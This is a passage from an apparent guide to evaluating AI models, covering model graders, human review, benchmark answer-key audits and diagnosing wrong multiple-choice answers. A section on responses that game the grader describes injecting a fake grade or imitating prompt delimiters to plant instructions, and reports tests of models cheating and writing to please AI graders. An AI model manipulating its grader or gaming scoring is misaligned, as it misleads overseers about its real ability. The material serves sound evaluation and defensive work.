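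The example prompt has a separate grade for refusals, so the evaluator can report accuracy on all the questions and on only those the model attempted. Comparing the two shows how much refusals lower the score.

Better prompts improved the Institute's graders more than any other change. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and including examples of graded responses both helped significantly. Taking the most common of several grades helped less and cost more, with little further gain after ten repeats. Changing the amount of randomness made no notable difference.

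Dubois and colleagues suggest asking the grader to quote the passage that supports its verdict, because graders sometimes claim that a response contains something it doesn't. The prompt should also state clearly that the job is to grade, because in their work on agents' transcripts, some graders continued the task in the transcript instead of assessing it.

### Biases in the grader

Graders that compare two responses can be sensitive to their order. In *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that swapping the order changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Scoring each response alone avoids the problem, but the grader may then be too generous or too strict overall, which Dubois and colleagues consider easier to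 correct.

Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading graders had inconsistent preferences in roughly a quarter of difficult cases. Some preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A.

Some graders favour longer responses. The size of this bias depends on the dataset, so Dubois and colleagues recommend measuring it on the responses being graded. One way is to take responses that people marked wrong and check whether the grader passes the long ones more often than the short ones. This check uses only wrong responses because longer responses may be better on average.

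The evidence that graders favour their own answers is mixed. Li and colleagues cite work in which models gave unusually high scores to their own text. The AI Security Institute found no such bias in its graders, and Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of it when three models compared answers with reference answers. Both groups gave their graders detailed guidance or a reference answer, which probably made the verdicts depend less on style. When a grader has neither, it is safer to use one from a different developer than the tested model's.

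Graders without a reference also tend to be too generous, as the high share of false passes in the agreement study suggests. Models show the same tendency when they judge research. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Its summary reports that current models were persistently too optimistic about whether the proposed methods would work. A high pass rate from a grader without a reference is therefore weaker evidence than a low one.

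### Responses that game the grader

A response can contain text meant to influence its own grade. The simplest example is "GRADE: C", which the grader might repeat or the program might read as the actual grade. Inspect reads only the last grade in the grader's reply, so it ignores a repeated "GRADE: C" if the grader gives its own grade afterward.

In a more careful attack, the response imitates the markers that separate it from the rest of the grading prompt, then adds false instructions after them. To prevent this, Inspect puts a new random code in the markers for every grading request and tells the grader to treat any marker without the code as part of the response. The tested model can't copy the code because the code is created after the model writes its response. Custom templates have this protection only if they include the code.

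The code doesn't stop a response from misleading the grader in ordinary prose. A grader without a reference answer may accept a confident but wrong explanation. Even with a reference answer, a grader may accept "1/8, or possibly 1/6" because one of the two answers matches. Chandak and colleagues didn't test responses that were vague or gave several answers. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under model grading.

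Some recent models exploit flaws in scoring much more often than others. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan with 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers cheated more than 10% of the time. The test covers cheating in general, so it doesn't show how often these models would deceive a model grader.

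A model can also write to please a grader without breaking any rules. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives his impression that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that isn't what the user wanted. A low cheating rate wouldn't contradict that impression.

### Where model graders fall short of experts

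Research proposals are hard to grade because nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed. The *TASTE* benchmark therefore uses the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers as its standard. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

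Scores from other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only at the edge of that range. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent tasks. Skill at such tasks evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement of research.

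The 77% applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for a clear preference. The researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time on unselected pairs before discussion. The benchmark therefore shows that models miss distinctions that experts find clear, but it provides little evidence about close cases.

The models made some of their errors because they gave too much weight to the question each proposal was meant to address. Despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, 42% of their explanations for the 18 pairs written for the same question were based mainly on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which suggests that it did worse than chance on the 18.

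More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. No other model improved consistently with more effort. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. This is a good reason not to treat the scores as either side's best work, but an automatic grader would often work under similar limits.

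### Checking a grader against human labels

The test builder can check how reliable a grader is by having people grade some of the same responses. The procedure below combines advice from Dubois and colleagues and from the AI Security Institute.

1. Collect responses from the models that the test will cover, and set some aside for a final check.
2. Choose a sample that includes passes, fails, borderline cases and every grade in the rubric. A sample of passes alone can't reveal false fails.
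3. Have people with the relevant expertise grade the sample without seeing the model's verdicts.
4. Calculate the share of right answers that the grader passes and the share of wrong answers that it rejects.
5. Read the disagreements, revise the prompt or guidance, and test the new version on the responses set aside in step 1.
6. Repeat the check whenever the grader changes or a very different model is tested.

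Step 4 needs two figures because a grader that passes everything can still have high overall agreement with people.

For rubrics with a middle grade, the Institute uses Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that can treat confusing "correct" with "partly correct" as less serious than confusing "correct" with "incorrect". Its finished question sets typically reach an alpha of 0.75 to 0.90. The Institute also compares the share of answers that experts mark correct with the share that the grader marks correct, separately for people and for each AI system. It does this separately because leniency toward a single model distorts comparisons more than slight leniency toward all answers.

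The Institute normally repeats the check when it tests a system from a new model family or one much more capable than earlier systems. Experts grade 50 of the new system's answers for each set of questions. Repeating the check is necessary because a grader that can spot a weak model's obvious mistakes may miss a stronger model's subtle ones.

When expert time is limited, a second model can help find the cases that need human review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a language model to label research papers, compared its labels with a second model's, and had a person review a sample of the disagreements. The person sided with the first model on 96 of 131 labels, or 73%. Reviewing only disagreements can't measure the overall error rate, because both models may make the same mistake.

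### Correcting the score

Once the builder knows the grader's error rates, simple arithmetic can correct the score. Let p be the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that the grader passes, and r the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The observed pass rate q combines the right answers that pass with the wrong answers that pass:

q = sp + (1 − r)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

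p = (q + r − 1) / (s + r − 1).

Suppose the grader passes 95% of right answers, rejects 80% of wrong ones and passes 60% of all responses. The true share of right answers is then (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.75, or about 53%. Among 1,000 responses, about 533 would be right, and 507 of those would pass. Another 93 of the 467 wrong responses would also pass, for a total of 600.

The correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test is a special case of this formula in which s is 1, because every answer the model knows passes. The chance level is the share of other answers that pass by luck. If s + r equals 1, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, and no correction can recover the true score.

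The corrected score is less precise than the original. For 500 responses with a pass rate of 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points. Dividing by 0.75 raises it to 2.9. The estimates of s and r add more error. If they come from 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the total standard error is about 4.1 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 61%, which includes the uncorrected score.

With only 50 human-graded answers, the standard error would be nearly seven points. That sample is large enough to reveal a bad grader but too small to correct the scores accurately.

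A more precise method is to have people grade a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the fails from the run itself. If 84 of 100 passes are right and 7 of 100 fails are right, the true rate is

0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.07 = 0.53.

This uses the same number of human grades as the previous example but has a standard error of about 3.0 points instead of 4.1. But the two shares depend on how good the tested model is, so the builder can't reuse them for another model.

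Reusing s and r for another model is also risky if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models each have an observed score of 60%, and the grader passes 95% of the right answers from each. If it rejects 80% of the first model's wrong answers but 90% of the second's, their true scores are 53% and 59%. The models would appear tied before correction, and also after correcting both scores with the grader's error rates on the first model.

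## Human review, and why it suits wrong answers in structured tests

Checking a model grader against human labels only works if the labels are right. In capability tests, people grade open answers and also inspect responses that a program has already scored, to find out why the model got an item wrong. Grading open answers is slow, and graders often disagree. Inspecting the wrong answers in a structured test is usually much less work, and it can uncover faults that the score doesn't show.

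### Grading open answers

A grader needs to know enough to catch a wrong answer that sounds right. School physics is enough for the half-life item, but harder material needs a specialist, often in a particular subfield. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six benchmarks and matched each problem to someone who worked in its subfield. They had enough people to cover only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are easier to find but less dependable. Balepur and colleagues didn't use them to judge multiple-choice items because an earlier study had found that crowdworkers disagreed with experts 25% of the time.

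Graders should also work blind, without knowing which model wrote a response or what score anyone else gave it. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), a study of rule-governed decisions, three reviewers separately checked 400 pairs of cases without seeing the models' judgements or each other's answers. They learned the intended change to each case only after judging its effect. In a test with open answers, the evaluator can remove the models' names, shuffle their responses together and hide any automatic scores.

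At least two people should grade part of the set independently, because one person's grades don't show which decisions were close. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, one author labelled every item and another labelled 50 random items for each kind of fault. They agreed more than 80% of the time on each kind.

When two graders disagree, they can discuss the response using the rubric, and a third person can decide if they remain split. Averaging their grades suits ratings of style better than judgements of correctness. If one grader passes an answer and the other fails it, half a point matches neither judgement. The evaluator should keep the grades from before the discussion, because agreement calculated from the later grades will look almost perfect.

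Human review takes time. If a 300-word answer takes five minutes to grade, two people who each grade 500 answers will spend about 83 hours in total, not counting any discussion. Commey estimates a cost of more than $1,000 for 1,000 items. The low end of that estimate is about a dollar an answer, which is too little to pay a physicist for five minutes of work. Training adds more time and expense. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, trained their reviewers for three weeks before letting them read research papers alone, and the task was so difficult that the team read fewer papers than planned.

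### How far to trust human grades

Mei and colleagues examined 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by language models. They looked for 20 details that a reader would need to assess or repeat the grading, counting even a brief mention. The median paper reported seven of the 20, and no paper reported them all.

About half of the papers described the instructions to graders, and 77% gave the number of graders, most often three. Of the papers with more than one grader, only 51% reported how well the graders agreed. About 30% explained how they settled disagreements, most often by majority vote. None used a statistical calculation to decide how many texts the graders should read.

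Poor reporting leaves readers unable to tell whether the grading was good. The study's own reviewers also had trouble judging consistently. After training, they agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes/no questions, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.51, even though most of these questions only asked whether a paper mentioned something. The check covered just five papers, so these figures are rough.

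Graders sometimes disagree because more than one verdict is reasonable. Suppose the half-life question asks for an explanation, and a response reads "12.5%, because it halves every 8 days". The response omits the number of halvings, which is three, so a careful grader could reasonably pass or fail it. If ten graders all consider both verdicts reasonable but must choose one, seven might pass it. The majority label is then "pass", and a model grader that fails the response counts as wrong, even though all ten people would have accepted its verdict.

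In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared this forced choice with letting people mark every rating they find reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. When they compared the judges with human labels in the usual way, they picked one that performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

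Toxicity is more open to dispute than radioactive decay, so the loss should be smaller on a capability test with clear targets. Graders should still be able to record that either verdict is defensible. If they do so often, the builder should rewrite the question or the rubric.

### Why people suit wrong answers

A structured test records very little about a failure. A wrong letter on the half-life item suggests a particular mistake, but the model may have guessed, or worked out 1/8 and then written the wrong letter. Someone has to read the response, preferably with the model's working, to find out which happened.

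Structured tests usually produce few wrong answers to review. A model that scores 92% on 500 items gets 40 wrong, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each can finish in under seven hours. The task is also narrower than grading an essay, because the reviewer only has to decide which of a few options is right and why the model missed it.

Reading failures becomes more useful as models improve, because wrong targets cause a larger share of the failures. Suppose 10 of the 500 targets are wrong, and a model fails those items because it never gives the same wrong answer. A model that solves 60% of the 490 sound items fails 196 of them, so the wrong targets cause about 5% of its failures. A model that solves 96% fails only about 20 sound items, so the wrong targets cause about a third.

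An automatic grader can't separate these cases because it assumes the target answer is correct. A specialist can reject the target. A capable model can too, if the evaluator asks it to check the item, but it may share the tested models' misconceptions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also recommends reading failed runs. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises evaluators to look for misread instructions, format errors and subtle refusals, and to sort failures into fixed categories so that they can track patterns from one run to the next.

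### Sorting failures by cause

Six categories cover most failures on structured tests.

| Cause | Example on the half-life item | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | The model halves only twice and chooses 1/4 | Stays a failure |
| Wrong answer key | The model chooses 1/8, but the stored target is 1/6 | Correct the target and rescore |
| Ambiguous question | The item asks for "the fraction after 24 days", and both 1/8 and 7/8 are options | Repair the item or drop it |
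| Extraction fault | The model writes "option (B)", and the program finds no letter | Fix the program and rescore |
| Refusal | The model declines to discuss radioactive material | Stays a failure, but report it separately |
| Misread instruction | The item clearly asks what remains, but the model works out what has decayed | Stays a failure, but check the wording if several models do it |

The order of the checks matters because a reviewer who reads a fluent response first may be persuaded that the question is faulty. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, physicists first decided whether the question was clear and its target correct, then judged the model's answer and chose a single cause.

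Extraction faults include cases where a program finds a correct answer but fails to recognise it as correct. In one physics problem, the target for the tension in a rope was √6P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the benchmark's program gave the answer a score of zero.

Misreading an instruction is still a model's mistake, but it reveals a different weakness from not knowing the subject. One quantum physics problem required finding three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, and adding them. In each of four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found all three but added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. Ansari and colleagues count this as a model error, but a separate label for misread instructions is useful because more physics training probably wouldn't fix this kind of mistake.

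"Ambiguous" is the easiest category to abuse, since a determined reviewer can find a second reading of almost any question. A simple safeguard is to have the reviewer write down the other reading and the answer it leads to. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used a stricter one. Whenever an auditor objected to an item, a second reviewer was told to defend the published answer, and the objection stood only if that reviewer rejected the answer too. In one group of questions, 60 of 68 objections stood. Both the auditor and the reviewer were models, but the same procedure would work with people.

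### What audits of answer keys have found

Many benchmarks never had this kind of check. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets, and 23% reported no quality control. Errors also persist for a long time. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) notes that benchmark builders freeze their targets at release, and that others copy those targets, including the mistakes, into later benchmarks.

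Gema and colleagues released MMLU-Redux, an early repair of MMLU, in 2024 after 14 experts had rechecked part of the benchmark by hand. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) relabelled 100 of the school mathematics questions the experts had checked and agreed with them on 99. On the remaining question, an expert had replaced a correct target answer with a wrong one.

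Vendrow and colleagues wanted to know whether the last few errors on nearly solved benchmarks came from the models or the questions. They gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several leading models and read every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong stored answers, removed badly written questions and named the results "platinum benchmarks". One arithmetic problem said there were 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but its stored answer was 2.

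They could compare errors before and after the repairs on 14 of the benchmarks. On eight of these, faulty items had caused more than half of the models' errors. The share was 77% on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 5% on MMLU's school mathematics. A score near the ceiling can therefore mean different things on different benchmarks, and someone has to read the items to find out which.

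The remaining failures were real, and some formed a pattern. On a problem about school buses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 by 6, got exactly 737 and then rounded up to 738. Vendrow and colleagues formed a hypothesis from this failure and tested it by generating similar problems whose answers were prime numbers. The model made the same mistake on 20% of them.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

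*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions, written by subject specialists and intended as the last broad academic test of its kind. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked 321 of the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions using one of those agents and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's developers later found a lower rate of 18% on a health-focused subset.

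According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts in the original review spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos also blames the developers' selection process, which favoured questions that leading models failed. This process is good at finding hard questions, but it also lets in questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong.

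*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, several models tried each item eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged. When an item looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the available experts could not settle them.

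Some of the 1,143 revised items needed changes only to the explanation, which doesn't affect the score. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on text-only items with a revised question or answer, and from 33% to 43% on the full text-only set. Correcting the faults raised the scores of all seven models in the main results but left their ranking unchanged, except for breaking a tie.

Ansari and colleagues went further by assigning a cause to each failure. On four of their six benchmarks, including the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, their physicists read the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt.

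| Benchmark | Failures | Faulty question or target | Grading fault | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| All six | 308 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 failures (6%) were real errors. The main fault also differed between benchmarks. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics score answers with fixed rules, and most of their failures were correct answers that the rules rejected but a better grader would accept. On the exam's physics questions, a better grader would have changed the result for only four answers, because most of the faults were in the questions and targets.

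The 6% doesn't apply to models in general, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a strong model and a weaker one would make many more real errors on the same items. Whether a question is missing an assumption is also partly a matter of judgement, since one physicist may consider a convention obvious while another wants it stated.

### Choosing which responses to read

A reviewer can read all 40 failures from a strong model, but not 4,000 failures from a large benchmark. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from every score category, including passes, and then adding cases that are likely to be informative:

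- The model should have succeeded but failed, or it failed an easy task after solving a harder one.
- Its result changed between repeated attempts.
- It barely passed or barely failed.
- It succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may mean that it found a shortcut.
- It ran into an error or a length limit.
- The case belongs to a rare category that matters, so a random sample would contain too few of its kind.

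They advise reading some transcripts in full but only the beginning and end of others, to cover more cases in the same time. Most of this advice also applies to structured tests. A single multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but a model's results can be borderline across repeated runs, for example if it chooses B in three out of five.

Results from other models can also help reviewers choose which items to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice item that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong target answers among the 25 multiple-choice items of one high-school exam. Land looks for items that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used unusual response patterns to choose items for experts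 to read. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the items they flagged were faulty.

A reviewer who picks the 20 strangest failures and finds ten wrong targets doesn't know how common wrong targets are overall. Estimating their frequency requires a random sample, and the evaluator should keep its results separate from those of the targeted search. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same limit, because its reviewers read only items that a strong model kept failing.

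### A 500-item case

Suppose a model gets 460 of 500 multiple-choice items right, a score of 92%. A reviewer reads all 40 failures and finds examples of all six causes except misread instructions.

| Cause | Failures | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key, and the model was right | 8 | Pass |
| Extraction fault on a right answer | 3 | Pass |
| Ambiguous question | 5 | Removed |
| Refusal | 2 | Fail |
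| Real error | 22 | Fail |

The model now has 460 + 8 + 3 = 471 passes. Dropping the five ambiguous items leaves 495, so the score is 471/495, or 95.2%. The failure rate has fallen from 8% to 4.8%. Anyone training the model can also study 22 real errors instead of 40 unexplained failures.

But this review could only have raised the score. Each failure either stayed a failure, became a pass or was removed from the test. No pass could become a failure, so the corrected score is too high if any of the 460 passes were undeserved.

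Some of the answers marked correct probably matched the stored answer through error or luck. The model may have made the same mistake as the item's author, happened to choose the stored answer to an ambiguous question, or guessed. If the 22 real errors were all blind guesses among four options, we would expect about seven other guesses to have been marked correct. A reviewer who sees only the letters can't identify those seven.

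Now suppose the reviewer also reads one pass in five, chosen at random. Of these 92 responses, two match a wrong target and one belongs to an ambiguous item. Multiplying by five gives an estimated ten false passes and five more ambiguous items among the 460. The score becomes

(471 − 10 − 5) / (495 − 5) = 456/490 = 93.1%.

Most of the gain from reading the failures has disappeared. The new figure is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on three responses. With two wrong targets in a sample of 92, the full set of passes could plausibly contain from 2 to about 33 wrong targets. That puts the score between roughly 88% and 95%, even if exactly five items are ambiguous. A larger sample would narrow the range. If a reviewer reads 100 random passes and finds no false ones, the rate of false passes is probably below 3%, or about 14 of the 460.

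### Audits that include passes

The physics audit shows the same problem at a larger scale. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 78.7% on the 116 that remained after the physicists removed 86 faulty ones. They had checked only questions that the model always failed in separate runs. If it also failed all 86 in the scored run, removing them would by itself raise the score from 47.3% to about 82%.

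Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved the removed problems correctly, so those problems weren't simply the hard ones. Their review of CMT-Benchmark, which wasn't limited to failures, supports this. The physicists repaired 29 of the benchmark's 50 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The old scores were clearly too low, but 78.7% on the exam's physics questions may be somewhat too high.

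Other audits have been designed from the start to include questions that models usually get right. For *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) mixed the 20 bioengineering questions that models got right most often with the 20 they got right least often, and had experts review them without knowing which were which. The experts flagged 21 of the 40. An audit of only the hardest questions would have left out half of this set. The rate can't be extrapolated to all 380 questions, because the sample excluded those of middling difficulty.

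*From Small to Large* used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 445 questions on which leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 tested models missed, and 60 random ones that all 12 solved. The auditor didn't know which group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before judging the official one. On 94 of the missed questions, at least eight models had objected to the official answer in the same way, by choosing another answer. The audit upheld a flag against 59 of these 94 questions (63%). The totals imply that it flagged at most six of the 60 solved questions.

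Faults seem to concentrate among failures, which is a good reason to read failures first. But a model's audit is poor evidence of this, because the auditor may agree with a wrong answer that other models share. The researchers have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied.

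A builder can avoid the bias altogether by choosing items for review without looking at any model's results. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects models, chose 150 of its 959 main items this way, and reviewers found a clear fault in one. The reviewers checked only whether the texts followed the intended design and assumed that the underlying facts were right, so the result gives little information about wrong targets.

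Passes on faulty items can also be informative. Land compared reward models, which score other models' responses during training, on items with apparently wrong targets. One leading reward model agreed with these targets 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. A model with knowledge of the subject should disagree with them, so this one may have learned the benchmark's answers.

Corrections should also apply to every model in a comparison. If reviewers read only one model's failures, they will find the incorrect target answers that lowered its score and miss those that lowered the other models' scores. On the exam's physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0% before the audit. The physicists used GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to decide which questions to check, and after the audit it led by three points. Vendrow and colleagues reduced this bias by reviewing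 every item that any of their models had missed.

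## Getting a model to write out its reasoning on a wrong multiple-choice answer

To find out why a model chose a wrong letter, an evaluator needs verbose reasoning, which is a written account of the model's steps towards the answer. Researchers call this account a chain of thought when the model writes it before answering. Reasoning models produce one by default, and most other models will if prompted.

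A few extra prompts are enough to get a model to explain why it chose a wrong answer. The explanation can be plausible and still leave out whatever decided the answer, so the procedure below ends by testing the explanation.

### The procedure

The procedure deals with one wrong answer at a time, after someone has confirmed that the question is clear and the answer key is correct.

1. Save the original prompt, the full reply and any recorded reasoning, along with the model version, the provider and all settings.
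2. Repeat the item unchanged about ten times, each time in a new conversation.
3. Ask for reasoning before the answer: "Solve the problem in numbered steps. Give every intermediate result and name any rule you use. Choose an option only after the last step, and end with ANSWER and its letter."
4. In a separate conversation, ask for the letter alone and then for an explanation: "Explain how you reached that answer, without changing it. Give the facts and calculations you used. If you guessed, say so."
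5. Ask for a verdict on each option: "Label every option correct or incorrect and show the calculation that decides it. Then end with ANSWER and a letter."
6. Shuffle the options and use the original prompt again.
7. Remove the options: "What fraction remains after 24 days? End with ANSWER and the fraction."
8. Have a person read the results, find the first wrong step and name a cause.
9. Change one thing that should matter if that cause is right, such as supplying a missing fact, and see whether the answer changes.

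The record should include the provider because different companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If the evaluator doesn't know which company served the original run, a later run that behaves differently is hard to interpret.

The repeats in step 2 show whether there is a stable error to explain. Answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. If the model picks C in all ten repeats, it probably does so at least 74% of the time. If it picks C in seven of the ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. An error that occurs one time in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten repeats, so its absence doesn't show that the first answer was a fluke.

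For an unstable error, the reviewer can compare a right reply with a wrong one to find the line where their reasoning diverges. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a more precise method, in which researchers restart a model from different points in its reasoning and record how the distribution of final answers changes. If nearly every restart before a certain sentence leads to B and nearly every restart after it leads to C, that sentence is a good place to look for the mistake.

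The prompts in steps 3 to 5 don't reveal that the original answer was wrong. A question such as "Why did you get this wrong?" prompts the model to reject its choice, and it may then solve the problem again and invent a mistake to explain its original answer.

Running steps 2 to 7 and two versions of step 9 ten times each takes about 80 runs per item. This costs little for a short question, but 40 failures would take 3,200 runs. An evaluator can save money by doing the first three steps on every failure and the rest only on errors that recur.

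### Diagnosing the half-life item

Suppose a model answers C, 1/6, to the half-life question, giving only the letter. The evaluator follows the procedure and gets these results.

| Version of the item, ten runs each | Result |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1/6 nine times, 1/8 once |
| Reasoning before the answer | 1/6 eight times, 1/8 twice |
| Explanation after the answer | 1/6 nine times, always explained as 1/(2 × 3) |
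| Verdict on each option | Accepts only 1/6 nine times, only 1/8 once |
| Options shuffled | 1/6 nine times, in every position |
| Options removed | "1/6" eight times, "1/8" twice |

The model still chooses 1/6 when the options are reordered, so a preference for position C can't explain the error. It also answers 1/6 when no options are given, so it isn't just picking an attractive distractor.

In the runs where the model reasons before answering, a typical reply correctly divides 24 by 8 to get three half-lives and states that the amount halves each time, but then computes 1/(2 × 3) = 1/6 instead of (1/2)³ = 1/8. The reviewer records a real error, with "multiplies 2 by the number of half-lives" as the suspected cause.

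If the model had chosen D, 1/4, it would probably have miscounted the half-lives. Its written steps might show that it counted the gaps between days 8, 16 and 24 and missed the first eight days. The two errors need different remedies, although both score zero.

Dubois and colleagues recommend turning a broad question such as "Why did the agent fail?" into a narrower one with a signal that someone can look for. Here the narrower question is whether the model knows how to combine half-lives once it has counted them. The evaluator can test this by adding one of two sentences to the original item:

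- "24 days is three half-lives."
- "To find the fraction left, multiply by 1/2 once for each half-life."

If the suspected cause is right, the model already counts correctly, so the first sentence should change nothing and the second should change its answer to 1/8. If the model chose 1/4 because it miscounted, the first sentence should correct the answer and the second shouldn't. Using both sentences helps avoid the common mistake of inferring a particular cause from a single hint that works, which is weak evidence because any extra text might make a model answer more carefully.

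If the model picks 1/6 in nine of ten runs without the second sentence and in one of ten with it, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A drop from nine to five is inconclusive, because with samples this small, a difference at least that large would appear about 14% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

Changing the number of days gives another test, because each mistake predicts its own wrong answers. The evaluator should ask these questions without options.

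| Days | Right answer | If the model multiplies 2 by the count | If it counts one half-life too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 24 | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 40 | 1/32 | 1/10 | 1/16 |

The 40-day question is the most useful for confirming the diagnosis. A model that answers 1/10 is almost certainly multiplying 2 by 5, since nothing else about the problem suggests that fraction. At 32 days the two mistakes lead to the same answer, so that question can't be used to tell them apart. At 16 days the faulty rule gives the right answer, so this model would pass a test made up of 16-day questions every time.

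### When asking for reasoning removes the error

In the example above, the model repeated its mistake while writing out its steps, but often this won't happen. In Hanna and Feng's test, reasoning before choosing cut GPT-4.1 mini's share of wrong MMLU answers from 18.2% to 10.9%, so it must have corrected at least 40% of the original errors. An evaluator who had that model reason first to find out why it failed would often get a correct solution and no explanation of the error.

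The same can happen when the evaluator raises a model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before replying. The International Network notes that more effort generally improves results, especially in advanced mathematics.

An error that disappears when the model writes out its reasoning suggests that the model can solve the item with written steps, and that the original test measured what it can do without them. Whether the error counts as a failure depends on how people will use the model. If they will let it reason, the original prompt understated its ability, but if the application needs an instant answer, the failure is real and the written solution does little to explain its cause.

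If the model explains its answer only after giving it, the wrong letter stays in place. Removing the options while still forbidding any working shows whether the model produces 1/6 without seeing it listed. The evaluator can also supply single facts without asking for reasoning. If adding "24 days is three half-lives" corrects the answer in most runs, the model was probably failing to count the half-lives when it had no room to write.

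A test builder can avoid much of this trouble by asking the model to write brief reasoning before each answer in the original run. Every wrong answer then comes with the steps the model wrote before it, and nobody has to recreate the failure. The score will measure the model's performance with written reasoning, so the builder should say so when reporting it.

### Before or after the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, so it would seem much more valuable than an explanation written afterwards. By then the letter is already fixed, and the model may be constructing a justification for an answer it reached in some other way.

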